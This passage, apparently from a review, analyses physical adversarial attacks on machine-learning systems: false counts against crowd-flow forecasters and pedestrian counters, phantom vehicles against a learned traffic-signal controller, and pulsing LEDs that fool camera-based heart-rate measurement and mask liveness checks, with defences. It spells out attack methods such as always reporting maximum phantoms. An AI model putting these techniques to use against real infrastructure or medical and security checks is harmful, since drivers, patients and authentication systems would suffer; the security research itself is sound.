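The paper's evidence that physical attacks are harder than digital ones is difficult to interpret. Its loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the attacker's target, so a smaller loss means a more successful attack. Ali and colleagues read most of their results this way, but where they define the measure, they write that a smaller value means a more robust model. In discussing the device budgets, they report that physical attacks had smaller losses than digital ones and conclude that physical attacks are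 harder. By the definition of the loss, that result would mean physical attacks are easier. "Smaller" may be a slip for "larger", and the conclusion follows only if it is.

The comparison also changes several conditions at once. The digital attacker could raise or lower every reading and usually had 500 steps. The physical attacker had a total budget, could only add devices, and had 20 queries. The 20-query limit is hard to justify for a white-box attacker, who could run a copy of the model as often as necessary.

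The physical attacks may not have been one-sided. Ali and colleagues write that they restricted physical perturbations to between 0 and ε, but their printed algorithm clips inflows to between −ε and ε and has no other step that removes negative values. The caption for the device-budget results also describes the attacker as digital. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, some perturbations subtracted devices instead of adding them, and the results overstate what a physical attacker could achieve.

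CaV-detect is useful against an attacker who edits the data, but it would hardly hinder one who drives real cars around the city. Ali and colleagues argue that it makes a physical attack even harder. It rules out many perturbations that an optimiser might propose, but real vehicles could not produce those anyway. A vehicle that moves between neighbouring cells adds one to an inflow and one to a nearby outflow, which keeps the input valid. A city that counts crossings once and stores the result will also always have a consistent history.

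Forcing the model to forecast a chosen map of the whole city is very demanding, and an attacker might care about only one station. Raising the forecast for one cell by 300 changes the average over 1,024 cells by only 0.3, so a citywide loss can hide a local attack like the one Zhang studied on roads. Using vehicle counts from 307 sensors, Zhang attacked five connected sensors and raised the error at those sensors from 6.2 to 28.4 vehicles per five minutes for one forecaster and from 6.2 to 152.7 for another. An attacker limited to adding vehicles might achieve less.

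Some services would also accept devices that do not exist. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) created false traffic jams on the navigation app Waze with vehicles simulated in software, in controlled tests on empty roads (*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*). *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks as remote and relatively cheap. For a service that trusts self-reported positions, 15,000 devices may therefore be a modest number. With a street counter that detects passing bodies, however, an attacker without access to the counter's computer has to put something in front of the sensor.

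Tavori and colleagues propose checking GPS-based traffic levels against vehicle counts from street cameras. They tested this on data from more than 200 cameras in Manhattan by artificially raising the recorded congestion. Their system detected 91.5% of attacks that added 0.05 to the traffic level and about 99% of stronger ones. To evade it, an attacker would also have to deceive the cameras.

Ali and colleagues' conclusion is most plausible for an attacker who wants to change the forecast for a whole city using real vehicles. Their experiments give little reason to extend it to attackers with local goals or to services that accept virtual devices.

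### Conservation on a street network

CaV-detect's validity rule has to be loose partly because a cell a kilometre wide can fill up or empty. A street junction holds few people, so a stricter rule applies there, similar to the one that Li and colleagues used for electric currents. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, use it to detect false data from pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Over an hour, almost everyone who walks into a junction also walks out:

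people walking in − people walking out = s

Here s is the net number who leave the street network there, for example by entering a building or a station.

Suppose 400 people an hour enter a junction from one street, and 250 leave by a second street and 150 by a third. An attacker raises the first count to 500. If all three streets have counters, the entry count now exceeds the exit counts by 100. If only the first street has a counter, the extra 100 people could have left by the other two, and the false count can be detected only if it conflicts with counters further away. Such gaps in coverage are usual in Melbourne, where the study's 58 counters cover 1.18% of 9,842 street segments (counting each direction separately).

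The system uses a neural network to estimate the flow on every segment and corrects the estimate whenever new counts arrive. Its alarm score combines the difference between predicted and reported counts with the amount by which the estimated flows break the conservation rule. The researchers also limit how large s can be at each junction. Without that limit, the model could account for any surplus by including a nonexistent crowd that enters a building.

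### The false-alarm guarantee

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration. They take the scores from July to December 2022, about 4,400 hours that they assume were free of attacks, and choose a threshold that only about 1% of those scores exceed. If future hours are statistically interchangeable with the calibration hours, the chance of a false alarm in any hour is at most 1%.

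Pedestrian counts vary with the seasons, so this condition does not hold, and the actual false-alarm rate was 2.4%. An adaptive version that keeps adjusting the threshold reduced the rate to 1.1%, or roughly two false alarms a week, but it guarantees only the long-run average rate. Neither version guarantees detection of an attack, and an attacker who had already corrupted the calibration data could undermine both.

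In a replay of pandemic data from March 2020 to October 2021, with no injected attacks, the adaptive system flagged 42% of hours in the first month. It adjusted after 19 days and flagged 6% of hours over the whole period. A fixed threshold flagged 36% of hours over the same period and never recovered.

### How much conservation limits an attacker

The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows the whole system and tries to distort its estimate of the city's pedestrian flows as much as possible without triggering an alarm. They measured the share of pedestrian-hours that the attacker could make the system assign to the wrong place.

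| Counters under the attacker's control | Distortion without the conservation rule | Distortion with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 58 | 9.4% | 4.3% | 54% |
| 20 of 58 | 62.8% | about 51% | 19% |

With five counters under the attacker's control, the reduction was 39%. It fell to 9% when the researchers replaced the street map with a graph that linked nearby places. Most of the protection therefore comes from knowing where people can walk. The figures are estimates, because a better search might find more damaging attacks.

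The rule helps less against larger attacks because an attacker with many counters can invent a plausible flow through several streets. The rule removes about 41% of the independent ways to falsify the flows undetected, whether the attacker controls one counter or 20, so the share removed does not explain the decline. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues infer that the options left to the stronger attacker are more useful.

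The rule also speeds up detection. When five counters reported coordinated false data, the system took a median of 31 hours to raise an alarm, compared with 95 hours without the rule and 93 for the best published detector tested. Against an attack optimised to evade it, the system took 64 hours, while the other detectors typically found nothing within a week. When the false data built up over 30 days, the median was 79 hours, and the system failed to detect 26% of cases within a week. The researchers nonetheless describe this slow attack as "effectively invisible" to every method over that period. Such delays may be acceptable for planning data, but an attack on a single evening's crowd warning would be over before the alarm was raised.

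All these attackers write false values into the data stream and can lower counts as well as raise them, so the study does not measure how much the conservation rule would limit an attacker who can only raise them. As with electric currents, such an attacker can still satisfy the rule by raising the counts on both sides of a junction. Someone who repeatedly triggers a single counter would find this harder, because the extra counts do not appear at the next counter. A group of real people who walk past both counters satisfies the rule, even if their presence misleads the forecast.

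## Simulated attacks with phantom vehicles at traffic signals

Some traffic signals count vehicles from radio messages that the vehicles send. A false message about a nonexistent vehicle raises the count just as a real message would. These phantom vehicles can lengthen a reported queue but cannot shorten it. In October 2026, Saleh and colleagues simulated such an attack on a learned signal controller and compared attackers who knew everything about the controller with attackers who knew nothing about it.

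### The junction and the attacker

The simulation copies a real junction in Cologne and its traffic. Four roads, or approaches, meet there, and the signals control two incoming lanes on each. Every ten seconds the controller selects one of eight phases, or sets of non-conflicting green lights. When the phase changes, the first three of the ten seconds are yellow.

The controller is a neural network that learned by trial and error to reduce queues and waiting times. It receives 16 readings, two for each lane: the number of queueing vehicles, divided by 40, and the time the first vehicle in the queue has waited, divided by 200 seconds. Without an attack, vehicles waited an average of 5.3 seconds under this controller, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable.

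The attacker controls the report from one approach and can only raise its two queue counts. In the main tests, the attacker could add up to 10 or 20 phantom vehicles per lane, for a total of 20 or 40. The attacker sees the true queues and waiting times on that approach and knows which phase the controller selects, but does not know the model's weights or the state of the other approaches. Saleh and colleagues cautiously assumed that the attacker leaves the reported waiting times unchanged. A real attacker could probably inflate those too and cause more delay.

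How hard it is to add twenty phantoms depends on how the system collects its data. If one device reports the total for an approach, an attacker who compromises it can add all twenty by inflating one number. If the system counts individual vehicles, the attacker needs a separate false identity for each phantom. The study does not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pass as twenty.

### The surrogate and the gradient step

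The attacker watches the junction in normal traffic and records the readings from one approach together with the phase the controller selected each time. The attacker then trains a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict the phase from those readings. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate trained on all four approaches.

Before each decision, the attacker uses the surrogate to find the phase a\* that the controller would probably select after an honest report, and then tries to make that phase less likely. If x is the attacker's view of the junction and p(a\* | x + δ) is the surrogate's probability for a\*, the attacker maximises

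J(δ) = −log p(a\* | x + δ)

For example, lowering the probability from 0.8 to 0.3 raises J from 0.22 to 1.20. To raise J, the attacker applies the one-sided form of projected gradient descent to the two queue counts and leaves the other 14 readings alone. Each step clips the total added to each count to between 0 and ε. The attack takes ten steps of 0.15ε, so a count that rises at every step reaches its cap after seven.

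A selfish attacker can instead maximise the total probability that the surrogate assigns to phases giving the attacker's own approach a green light.

### How much delay each attacker caused

Saleh and colleagues ran each attack on eight random variations of the traffic and averaged the waiting time over all vehicles in the network.

| Attacker | Ten phantoms per lane | Twenty phantoms per lane |
|---|---|---|
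| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random inflation | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Surrogate trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Surrogate trained on all approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always reports the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The attacker who always reports the maximum did at least as well as the attackers who had a surrogate, gradients and a view of the junction, and needs none of these. In a separate set of ten runs with ten phantoms per lane, an attacker who had the controller's own weights but could still inflate only the same two counts raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds for the attacker using the surrogate.

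The attack also worked when traffic was 20% lighter or heavier. With twenty phantoms per lane, the average wait rose from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds in lighter traffic and from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds in heavier traffic.

To check whether the weakness was specific to one controller, Saleh and colleagues trained five more in the same way and repeated the surrogate attack with ten phantoms per lane. The average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with individual controllers ranging from 10.0 to 13.3. All five were vulnerable, but less so than the controller in the main tests. They did not repeat the other attacks, so the evidence that reporting the maximum matches the surrogate comes from one controller at one junction.

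The average wait under each of these attacks was shorter than the 38.9 seconds under the fixed timetable. An operator who responded to an alarm by switching to that timetable would therefore have made the average wait longer. A better timetable might change this, but the comparison shows that fallback plans need testing too.

### Who waits

Nearly all the extra delay fell on other drivers. With ten phantoms per lane, the surrogate attack raised the average wait on the other three approaches from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The attacker's share of the green time rose from 46% to 66%, and reached 72% with twenty phantoms per lane. The lights changed less often during the attack, so extra yellow time did not cause the delay.

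A simpler controller, which always gives a green light to the approach with the longest queue, shows why phantoms are effective. If an attacker adds ten phantoms to an empty approach, vehicles on another approach have to wait until eleven have gathered there. The phantoms remain after those vehicles leave, so the next vehicles also have to wait until there are eleven. With twenty phantoms, 21 vehicles have to gather, which takes about twice as long. The surrogate's results fit this pattern, with about 10 seconds of added delay for ten phantoms per lane and 22 for twenty.

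### Why knowledge of the model hardly mattered

An attacker who can only raise two vehicle counts on the same approach has few choices. More vehicles in either lane generally make a green light for that approach more likely, so the attacker can guess the effect of adding vehicles without seeing the model. Raising every count is provably the best attack under certain conditions, which may not hold exactly for this neural network but seem to hold closely enough.

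The number of phantoms added may explain the poor result for random inflation better than the lack of structure to which Saleh and colleagues attribute it. If the random amounts are spread evenly between zero and the cap, they average half the cap, so a cap of twenty would add ten phantoms per lane on average. Random inflation with that cap gave 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from always adding ten.

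An attacker with full access might achieve more than this result shows. The gradient attack is designed to change the next phase, which is only indirectly related to delay. When the controller is already about to give the attacker's approach a green light, adding phantoms makes that phase more likely, so the gradient attack would add none. Always reporting the maximum keeps the light green in those cases, which may be why it did slightly better. An attacker who knew the controller and planned several minutes ahead might do better still, but the study did not test one.

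Knowledge would probably matter more to an attacker who could add phantom vehicles on several approaches to an intersection. Adding ten to every approach would leave the differences between the queues unchanged, so the attacker would have to choose where to add them.

The surrogate has two remaining advantages, according to Saleh and colleagues. It lets the attacker choose between causing general disruption and gaining green time, and it alters fewer reports. The evidence for the first is weak. The study gives no separate delay figures for the two objectives, and an attacker who always reports the maximum also shifts the delay to the other approaches (18.3 seconds there, compared with 2.1 on the attacker's own). The second is clearer but modest, since the surrogate attack altered 77% of reports instead of all of them. An attacker who acted only when the surrogate's decision was close altered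 4% and caused no measurable delay, although a different threshold might have worked better.

### What the jump to 56 seconds measures

The study's most powerful attacker knows the weights and can raise or lower all 16 readings. This attacker increased the average wait to 56.4 seconds, compared with 17.0 for an attacker who knows the weights but can only inflate two counts. Saleh and colleagues conclude that physical limits restrict the damage much more than ignorance of the model does. That is a fair reading of the two numbers, but the gap should not be attributed to the ban on subtraction, because the attackers also differ in how many readings they can change.

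The two attackers differ in access as well as in sign. If the same cap applies to every reading, the unrestricted attacker can change the queue counts by 80 vehicles in total instead of 20, and can also change each of the eight waiting times by up to 50 seconds. Separating the two effects requires two more attackers, both with full knowledge of the weights:

| Readings the attacker can change | Can only raise them | Can raise or lower them |
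|---|---|---|
| Two queue counts on one approach | 17.0 s | not tested |
| All 16 readings | not tested | 56.4 s |

The difference between the columns in each row would measure the effect of the sign limit at that level of access. Both rows are necessary because the effect may depend on access. An attacker who can reach only one approach might gain from subtraction by hiding a real queue there, but one who can reach every approach may hardly need it, since raising the other three counts has much the same effect on a comparison of queues as lowering the fourth.

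All four attackers would need the same traffic, objective and number of gradient steps. The experiment should also reject negative queue counts. With average waits of about five seconds, many queues must be short or empty, so an attacker restricted to valid reports would often have little to subtract. Part of the 56.4 seconds may come from negative counts that no real system would accept.

A further test would show whether the controller ignores a uniform increase in all its readings. If it does, an attacker who can add to every reading could, with twice the cap, achieve the same effect as one who can also subtract.

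### Earlier attacks on signals

Research on false vehicle messages began with attacks on a conventional optimiser. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and tested at real junctions in Arizona and California. They assumed that digital certificates prevented false identities, so the attacker had one vehicle and could lie only about its position and speed. In simulation, that vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1%, which made traffic worse than it would have been without I-SIG. The system planned only a few stages ahead to save computing time, so a single late arrival could determine the whole plan.

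In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic* (2020), Huang, Wong and colleagues attacked the same system without knowing its algorithm, using a set of decision trees as a surrogate for it. They noted that a false stopped vehicle cannot shorten the observed queue. One phantom with a late arrival time raised total delay by 19%, while an attack with up to ten phantoms that changed only the vehicle counts raised it by 23%. The number of phantoms is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength when each one can also report a false arrival time.

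Vehicles can also collude. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 vehicles in Monaco, 30 of which could each report itself as up to ten vehicles. When the 30 always reported ten, their average wait fell from 15.3 to 1.95 seconds. A trained strategy cut it to 1.15 seconds but raised everyone else's from 25.3 to 40.9. Always reporting ten therefore achieved about 94% of the trained strategy's reduction. Training helped because colluders at the same junction sometimes wanted different signal phases, and one could give way to another. A vehicle could also report itself as zero vehicles, so the attack was not limited to adding signal.

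Newer systems may make phantoms easier to create. Some let each connected car report the other vehicles its sensors detect, so an attacker posing as one car can report several more that don't exist. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *WIP: Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, used this method to raise average delay by 62.5% under a learned controller. According to Dutch News' *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020), security experts also showed that they could hack a real system, installed by ten Dutch councils, in which cycle lights respond to a smartphone app.

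### Repairing the readings before the controller uses them

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is a defence that tries to reconstruct the true traffic state and passes the result to an unchanged controller. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data in small steps. The model takes in the current readings, earlier traffic states and the previous signal phase. If some readings are missing, it keeps the others and fills the gaps. After training on several cities, the model can adapt to a new one with about 100 samples.

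The tests used simulated traffic based on data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Average travel times were shorter with MDRC than with RobustLight, an earlier diffusion-based defence, by 6.77% under noise and deliberate attacks and by 12.75% when sensors for one or two of the four directions failed. But with the strongest uniform noise and a rule-based controller called Advanced-MaxPressure, travel times were longer with MDRC than with no defence in four of five data sets.

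MDRC is fast enough for practical use. In a 9.16-hour run with real roadside radars and a commercial signal controller, processing took an estimated 38 milliseconds per one-second cycle. The run tested whether the parts worked together, not whether they could resist an attack.

None of the tests involved an attacker who could only inflate counts. The noise and the deliberate attacks could raise or lower readings, and the simulated failures set them to zero. A steady surplus of ten vehicles on one approach, by contrast, looks like ordinary demand, so a model that has learned to remove random errors may well leave it in place.

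The test closest to a phantom attack is the failure of all sensors for one direction, because a defender who distrusts an approach could discard its readings and use MDRC to fill them in. On the Jinan and Hangzhou data, travel times with MDRC were shorter than without any recovery in all 15 comparisons, but shorter than with RobustLight in only eight. This suggests that MDRC could limit the damage from phantoms if something else identified the approach under attack.

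MDRC assumes that a separate detector has flagged the false readings. Li and colleagues tested an imperfect detector in Jinan with half the readings missing. Average travel time was 704 seconds without recovery, 485 when the detector found 60% of the missing readings, and 386 when it found 80%. However, the detector never flagged a correct reading. Flagging correct readings could be harmful when defending against phantom vehicles, because MDRC might replace a real queue after a football match with its estimate of the usual, shorter one.

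Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, look for false identities by clustering vehicles by trajectory, and report a 99% detection rate in sparse regions. Their method could help against an attacker who invents individual vehicles, but it would not help against a compromised device that sends only an inflated total, because a total contains no trajectories.

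A defence against phantoms could also use the reported count as an upper limit for the reconstruction, because an attacker who can only add vehicles cannot make the reported queue shorter than the true one. For a reported queue of 12, a reconstructed value of 15 should be lowered to 12, while a value of 3 could be kept. MDRC discards this information when it treats a suspicious reading as missing.

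## LED light against remote pulse measurement

Most of the attacks on crowd forecasts and traffic signals described so far were simulations. In 2021, Speth and colleagues used a real lamp to attack remote photoplethysmography (rPPG), which estimates a person's heart rate from video of the face. They first restricted the attack step by step in software. Limiting it to adding light made almost no difference, while the lamp itself and the way the software processed the colours mattered far more.

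### How a camera measures a pulse

Each heartbeat briefly increases the amount of blood in the skin. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so the skin then reflects slightly less light. The change is often smaller than one unit on a camera's scale of 0 to 255, but software can measure it by averaging thousands of pixels. The software averages the red, green and blue channels separately in every frame, combines the three series into one waveform, and finds the strongest rhythm. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles per second means a heart rate of 72 beats per minute (bpm).

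Measuring a pulse remotely takes several seconds of video. In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), a study of pulse signals in real and fake videos, errors relative to a reference measurement had a standard deviation of 1.39 bpm with ten-second windows and 4.15 bpm with five-second windows. An attacker therefore has to keep up a false rhythm for several seconds, but can start at any moment.

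Speth and colleagues attacked three methods. RPNet is a neural network that takes a stack of video frames and returns a pulse waveform. CHROM and POS are older methods that combine the three colour channels with simple formulas meant to cancel changes in lighting and movement.

A false heart rate could mislead a doctor on a video call, and researchers are extending remote pulse measurement to everyday use. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (2025) measures heart rate through the phone's camera during normal use. It suggests taking a measurement only after the phone has recognised its owner's face. This would prevent mix-ups between people but would not stop an attacker from shining a lamp on the owner.

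### An algorithm for one lamp

The attack algorithm, the constrained momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (C-MI-FGSM), requires full knowledge of RPNet's weights. The attacker chooses a false heart rate and draws the waveform the network should return. Let J be a score that rises as the network's output gets closer to this waveform.

The algorithm starts with the original video and calculates the gradient of J for every colour value of every pixel in every frame. Because a lamp cannot change single pixels, the algorithm then averages the gradient over all N pixels of a frame:

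G(t, c) = (1/N) · Σ ∂J/∂x(p, t, c), summed over the pixels p

Here t is the frame and c is the colour channel. If a lamp raised every pixel equally, the sum of the pixel gradients would be exactly the effect of a small increase in its light, and the average has the same sign as that sum. This is an approximation, because a lamp below the chin lights some parts of the face more than others. For ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second and 64 × 64 pixels, averaging reduces the number of values the attacker must choose from about 3.7 million to 900.

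Gradient clipping then discards the negative values, and momentum keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly. Finally, the algorithm raises each frame's colours by a small fixed step wherever the remaining value is positive and repeats the cycle.

The result is a schedule of added red, green and blue light tailored to one video. An attacker cannot know a live victim's heartbeats in advance, so Speth and colleagues also used a general pattern that changes colour periodically at the false heart rate.

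### What each restriction cost in software

Speth and colleagues tested the attack on RPNet with videos of 11 people. The success rate is how often the network's estimate followed the attacker's target.

| Digital attack on RPNet | Success |
|---|---|
| Raises or lowers any pixel | 99.9% |
| Only adds light, equally across the image | 99.9% |
| The same, with a general pattern | 92.9% |

Unlike the first attacker, the second could not control single pixels or subtract light, but these limits had no measurable effect. One would expect this of a model that responds to rhythm and largely ignores a constant offset in brightness.

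However, the signed attacker may still be stronger, even though both success rates are close to 100%. The one-sided attacker has only half the amplitude, but that may already be enough to control the network almost every time. With a much smaller cap on amplitude, the signed attacker might do better.

The general pattern needed a stronger light signal because it leaves the real pulse in the video. Suppose the real pulse contributes p(t) and the attacker wants the network to detect q(t). An attacker who has the video can add q(t) − p(t), plus enough constant light to keep the sum above zero. This cancels the real pulse. The general pattern contains only q(t) and a constant, so the false pulse has to be strong enough to overpower the real one.

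### The lamp and four volunteers

For the physical test, Speth and colleagues recorded 20 videos of four people with a light-emitting diode (LED) close to the face. In 16 of the videos the LED pulsed at a target rate of 40, 120, 200 or 300 bpm, and the other four were controls without an attack.

| Method | Success of the LED attack |
|---|---|
| POS | 93.0% |
| RPNet | 29.8% |
| CHROM | 5.9% |

The attack raised RPNet's average error from 0.06 to 26.9 bpm, so it was seriously disruptive even though it usually missed its target. Its success rate was far below the 92.9% that the general pattern achieved in software. The restriction to adding signal cannot explain this drop, because the software attack had the same restriction.

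The lamp's power and its distance from the face are more likely causes. Light from a small lamp weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so moving the lamp twice as far away leaves about a quarter of the light on the face. To make up for this, the attacker needs a lamp about four times as powerful, which the victim is more likely to notice. Daylight or bright room lighting would also reduce the LED's share of the light on the face.

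A lack of light cannot be the whole explanation, because POS followed the LED nearly every time on the same kind of recordings that the other two methods processed. The false rhythm must therefore have been stronger than the pulse in at least one combination of the colours.

These percentages are rough because only four people were tested. A success rate of 29.8% could mean the attack worked almost perfectly on one volunteer and hardly on the others, or it worked some of the time on everyone. Skin tone may also matter, since fewer measurements in the smartphone study succeeded for people with the darkest skin. A weaker pulse signal would be easier to drown out, but darker skin also reflects less of the lamp's light, and four volunteers are too few to show which effect is larger.

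The choice of target heart rates also affects the average error. If someone's pulse is 75 bpm, an estimate that follows a 300 bpm lamp is wrong by 225 bpm, while one that follows a 120 bpm lamp is wrong by 45, so the average depends heavily on the least believable target. A nurse or a simple rule would probably reject a reading of 300, which is far outside the normal range for an adult. A false reading of 120 could pass for exercise or a fever, so it may do more harm despite the smaller error.

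If the four targets count equally, a method that always rejected 300 bpm could have followed the lamp at most 75% of the time. POS followed it 93.0% of the time, so it must often have accepted 300 bpm. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* uses a filter that keeps only rhythms between 42 and 180 bpm. Such a filter would have removed the 200 and 300 bpm targets and weakened the 40 bpm target, leaving only the 120 bpm target intact.

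### Two colour formulas and a filter

POS and CHROM are similar methods, so the gap between 93.0% and 5.9% is surprising. Speth and colleagues traced CHROM's resistance to its filter. CHROM's average error under attack was 2.69 bpm with the usual filter, 36.28 bpm with the filter moved elsewhere in the processing, and 86.26 bpm with no filter. The four targets are on average 107.5 bpm away from a pulse of 75 bpm, so the last error suggests that CHROM without its filter mostly tracked the lamp.

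The formulas help to explain how a filter can matter so much. Both methods first divide each colour channel by its average over time, which gives R, G and B. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, a study of pulse-based deepfake detectors, gives the formula for CHROM:

X = 3R − 2G, Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B, output = X − αY

The factor α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. POS uses other combinations:

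U = G − B, V = G + B − 2R, output = U + βV

where β is the standard deviation of U divided by that of V.

As an invented example, suppose a pulse changes R, G and B by 3, 8 and 5 ten-thousandths, and a lamp with a different rhythm changes them by 50, 70 and 50. Then α is about 0.17 and β is about 0.95.

| Source | X | Y | CHROM output | U | V | POS output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | −7 | 5 | −7.9 | 3 | 7 | 9.7 |
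| Lamp | 10 | 70 | −2.2 | 20 | 20 | 39.1 |

The software selects the strongest rhythm, regardless of its sign. Under the same light, that rhythm is the pulse with CHROM but the lamp with POS. CHROM's subtraction removes most of the lamp's signal, which moves X and Y in the same direction, but keeps the pulse, which moves them in opposite directions.

This cancellation works only if α has a suitable value. Suppose the room also slowly brightens and dims, changing all three channels by 70. X and Y then each change by 70, and α rises to about 0.72. The lamp now contributes −40.2 to the output and the pulse only −10.6, so CHROM follows the lamp too. CHROM normally avoids this by filtering slow changes out of X and Y before it calculates α. Filtering only the output would remove the slow change, but α would already be wrong.

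This is only a possible explanation, because the real LED may have mixed its colours differently. A lamp whose colours resembled those of the pulse would pass through both formulas, so CHROM's good result does not mean it is secure against other lamps.

A method that copes well with ordinary changes in light can still do badly under an LED attack. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* cites an earlier comparison in which formula-based methods, including POS, handled varying light better than neural networks did. Under the LED attack, however, POS did much worse than the network.

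### Masks and liveness checks

Some face-recognition systems use the pulse to check that a living person is in front of the camera. A printed photo or a mask has no blood flow, so in theory it should fail the check. *rePPG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector of this kind that recognised fake faces with 99.74% accuracy.

Speth and colleagues shone their LED on 3D-printed face masks and found that it could create a strong periodic pulse signal. They counted an attack on a mask as successful if the estimated heart rate was within 2 bpm of the LED's rate. A mask has no true heart rate, so this definition differs from the one used for the volunteers, and the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

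The narrow margin is useful because a neural network may report a pulse even when there is nothing to measure. *Hallucinated Heartbeats* (Speth, Vance and colleagues, 2023) describes such failures on videos with no live person or a lot of noise. Such a false reading would rarely fall within 2 bpm of the lamp's rate by chance, so a match shows that the lamp controlled the estimate.

Masks are an easier target than people because they have no real pulse to compete with the lamp, and an impostor can place the lamp as close to the mask as the camera's view allows. A liveness check may also accept any plausible heart rate, so the attacker may not need to hit an exact value. The limits on power and distance that protected some of the volunteers would therefore protect a liveness check less.

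### Defences against a pulsing lamp

Speth and colleagues propose defending against the attack with filtering, several colour projections, and an added thermal camera. A filter for the normal range of heart rates is easy to add and would block attacks that target the most extreme rates, but an attacker can choose a rate inside the range.

Comparing several colour projections would help when a lamp affects them differently. In the invented example, CHROM returns the real heart rate while POS returns the lamp's, and this disagreement could trigger a warning. The system would still have to distinguish an attack from ordinary interference. *Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation with Clean Ground Truth for Evaluation* (2020) found that flicker from a computer monitor severely degraded its measurements, and many people sit in front of a monitor during a video call.

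A thermal camera records heat instead of visible light, so a small visible LED should hardly affect it. It is probably the strongest of these defences, but ordinary phones and laptops don't have one.

Software can also compare the face with the background. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* measures the rhythms in two background areas and subtracts them from those in the face. This should work well against a flickering ceiling lamp, but less well against an LED close to the chin. If the LED is 20 centimetres from the face and two metres from the wall, the wall receives only about 1% as much of its light as the face does.

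A more promising check uses the timing of the pulse across the face. Blood takes time to travel, so different areas of skin change colour at slightly different moments, while light from a lamp reaches all of them practically at once. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* reports preliminary experiments suggesting that the pattern of blood flow can reveal deepfakes. The same check should also detect a single lamp, although the study did not test this.

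*Hallucinated Heartbeats* proposes a network that detects abnormal input instead of always returning a pulse. This should help when the video is noisy or shows an empty chair. A smooth false pulse from a lamp looks much more like a real pulse than those inputs do, so a designer would need to include such lamps in the tests.

Sensors that touch the skin, such as those in smartwatches, use their own light and can measure the surrounding light separately and subtract it, a defence that most cameras lack. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, found this feature in about 82% of the sensors they surveyed and concluded that it greatly weakens attacks with external light. They therefore placed a liquid-crystal panel over the sensor to block a varying share of the sensor's own light. Subtracting the surrounding light gave little protection against this attack, because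 the panel removes light instead of adding it. In experiments with 36 people and three commercial sensors, the panel imitated the presence or absence of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with 96.7% success, and another person's pulse with 91.2%.

### Attacks since 2021

Later research has confirmed that false light can mislead remote pulse measurement, but no study seems to have repeated the comparison between signed and one-sided attacks. *Oulu Remote-Photoplethysmography Physical Domain Attacks Database (ORPDAD)* (Savic and Zhao, 2024) is the closest follow-up. It presents a data set of physical attacks that change the lighting, use movement or conceal the skin. Savic and Zhao tested formula-based methods and several types of neural network on it, and they call for more secure designs. Concealment removes signal, so the data set is not limited to attackers who can only add light.

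Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting is Unreliable*, misled 11 pulse-measurement methods on two data sets with lighting changes too subtle to notice. Their attack edits the finished video, so it can darken a face as well as brighten it. The results show that the weakness extends well beyond the three methods in the LED study, but not what a lamp could do to those 11 methods. Zhang, Guo and colleagues also offer the technique as a way for people to hide their heart rate from anyone who analyses their videos.

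Work on making the methods robust has mostly dealt with ordinary lighting. *Exploring Remote Physiological Signal Measurement under Dynamic Lighting Conditions at Night* (2025) recorded 784 one-minute videos of 98 people under four lighting conditions, with a dimmable desk lamp about 2.5 metres away. *Illumination-Robust Camera-Based Heart-Rate Estimation for Physiological Sensing in Robots* (2026) used three steady levels of brightness. Neither study tested a lamp that pulses at the rate of a heartbeat. A method could pass both tests and still measure such a lamp's rhythm instead of the person's pulse, since a steady change in brightness has no pulse-like rhythm.

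Attackers who can edit a video don't need a lamp. *PulseEdit*, a method for removing or replacing the pulse in a face video, got past pulse-based liveness checks and deepfake detectors. Kim and colleagues wrote chosen pulses into videos, and software recovered the heart rates with an average error of 1.10 bpm on one data set. *Heartian* (2026) gives computer-generated heads a chosen heart rate that standard software can read. Deepfakes may also contain a pulse by accident, as in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, where they inherited it from the video that controlled their movements.

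A false pulse does not always help the attacker, because some pulse-based detectors do not respond to the pulse. Harraq trained such classifiers on real videos and on forgeries that animate a single photo. The classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly, but did equally well when given only the background. Adding an artificial pulse to the colour signals of the forgeries raised the share accepted as real only from 2.0% to 2.5%. This seems to conflict with the results of *PulseEdit*, but the two studies tested different detectors, and editing a whole video can change more than its pulse.

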